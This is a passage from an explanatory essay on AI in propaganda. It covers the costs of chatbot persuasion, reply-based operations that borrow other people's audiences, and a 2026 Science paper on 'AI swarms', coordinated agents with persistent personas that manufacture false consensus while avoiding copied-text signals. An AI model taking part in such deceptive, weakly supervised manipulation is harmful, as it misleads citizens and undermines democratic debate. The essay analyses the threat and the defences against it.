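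Goldstein and colleagues write that a propagandist needs a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute the output, and an audience inclined to believe it. Making text easier to produce does not help with the last two. The Agency also seems to have had more trouble finding an audience than producing text, since a handful of its Twitter accounts drew most of the retweets.

In 2025, Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter through a chatbot would cost between 48 and 74 dollars, including the cost of getting people to talk to it, compared with about 100 dollars for ordinary campaigning. But campaigns could expand their ordinary methods much more easily, because few voters will talk to a political chatbot.

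The argument is weaker where somebody else supplies the audience. A reply beneath a popular post reaches that post's readers, which is how the 686 accounts worked. People who post on ChangeMyView have asked for an argument. Officials have to consider relevant comments on a proposed rule, whoever sent them. In all three places an operator needs no followers, but does need many varied messages that respond to what somebody has just said. Models can also help build trust. A troll farm has to pay someone to chat pleasantly about football for six months, and using a language model instead would cost very little.

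### Swarms

The newest warning, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, January 2026), starts from that last possibility. It describes groups of AI agents that keep stable identities and memories, work towards a common aim while varying what they write, and adjust to people's reactions with little human supervision. One of its 22 authors, Filippo Menczer, was among the Indiana researchers who measured how bots spread low-credibility articles. The idea resembles the "machine persona" of 2019, except that the agents now coordinate among themselves.

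According to the Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*, the main danger is a false consensus, in which people change their views or stay silent because everyone around them seems to agree. Like the 500 accounts that shared one post, a swarm would aim to amplify a message, but it would do so through conversation, leaving no copied text or burst of simultaneous retweets. The proposed defences are for platforms to look for statistically unlikely agreement and to reduce the rewards for fake engagement. Such a test would have its own false positives, since members of a church or a union may really agree and may post on the same evening.

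No one has yet documented a swarm of this kind. The commercial network of April 2025 came closest. A model controlled when more than a hundred accounts acted, but people set the network's aims and its posts attracted little attention. The lack of known cases is only weakly reassuring, because a successful operation would look like ordinary people agreeing, and outsiders have lost much of their ability to check. Twitter restricted access to its data, and then in August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers and journalists had used to track how posts spread on Facebook.
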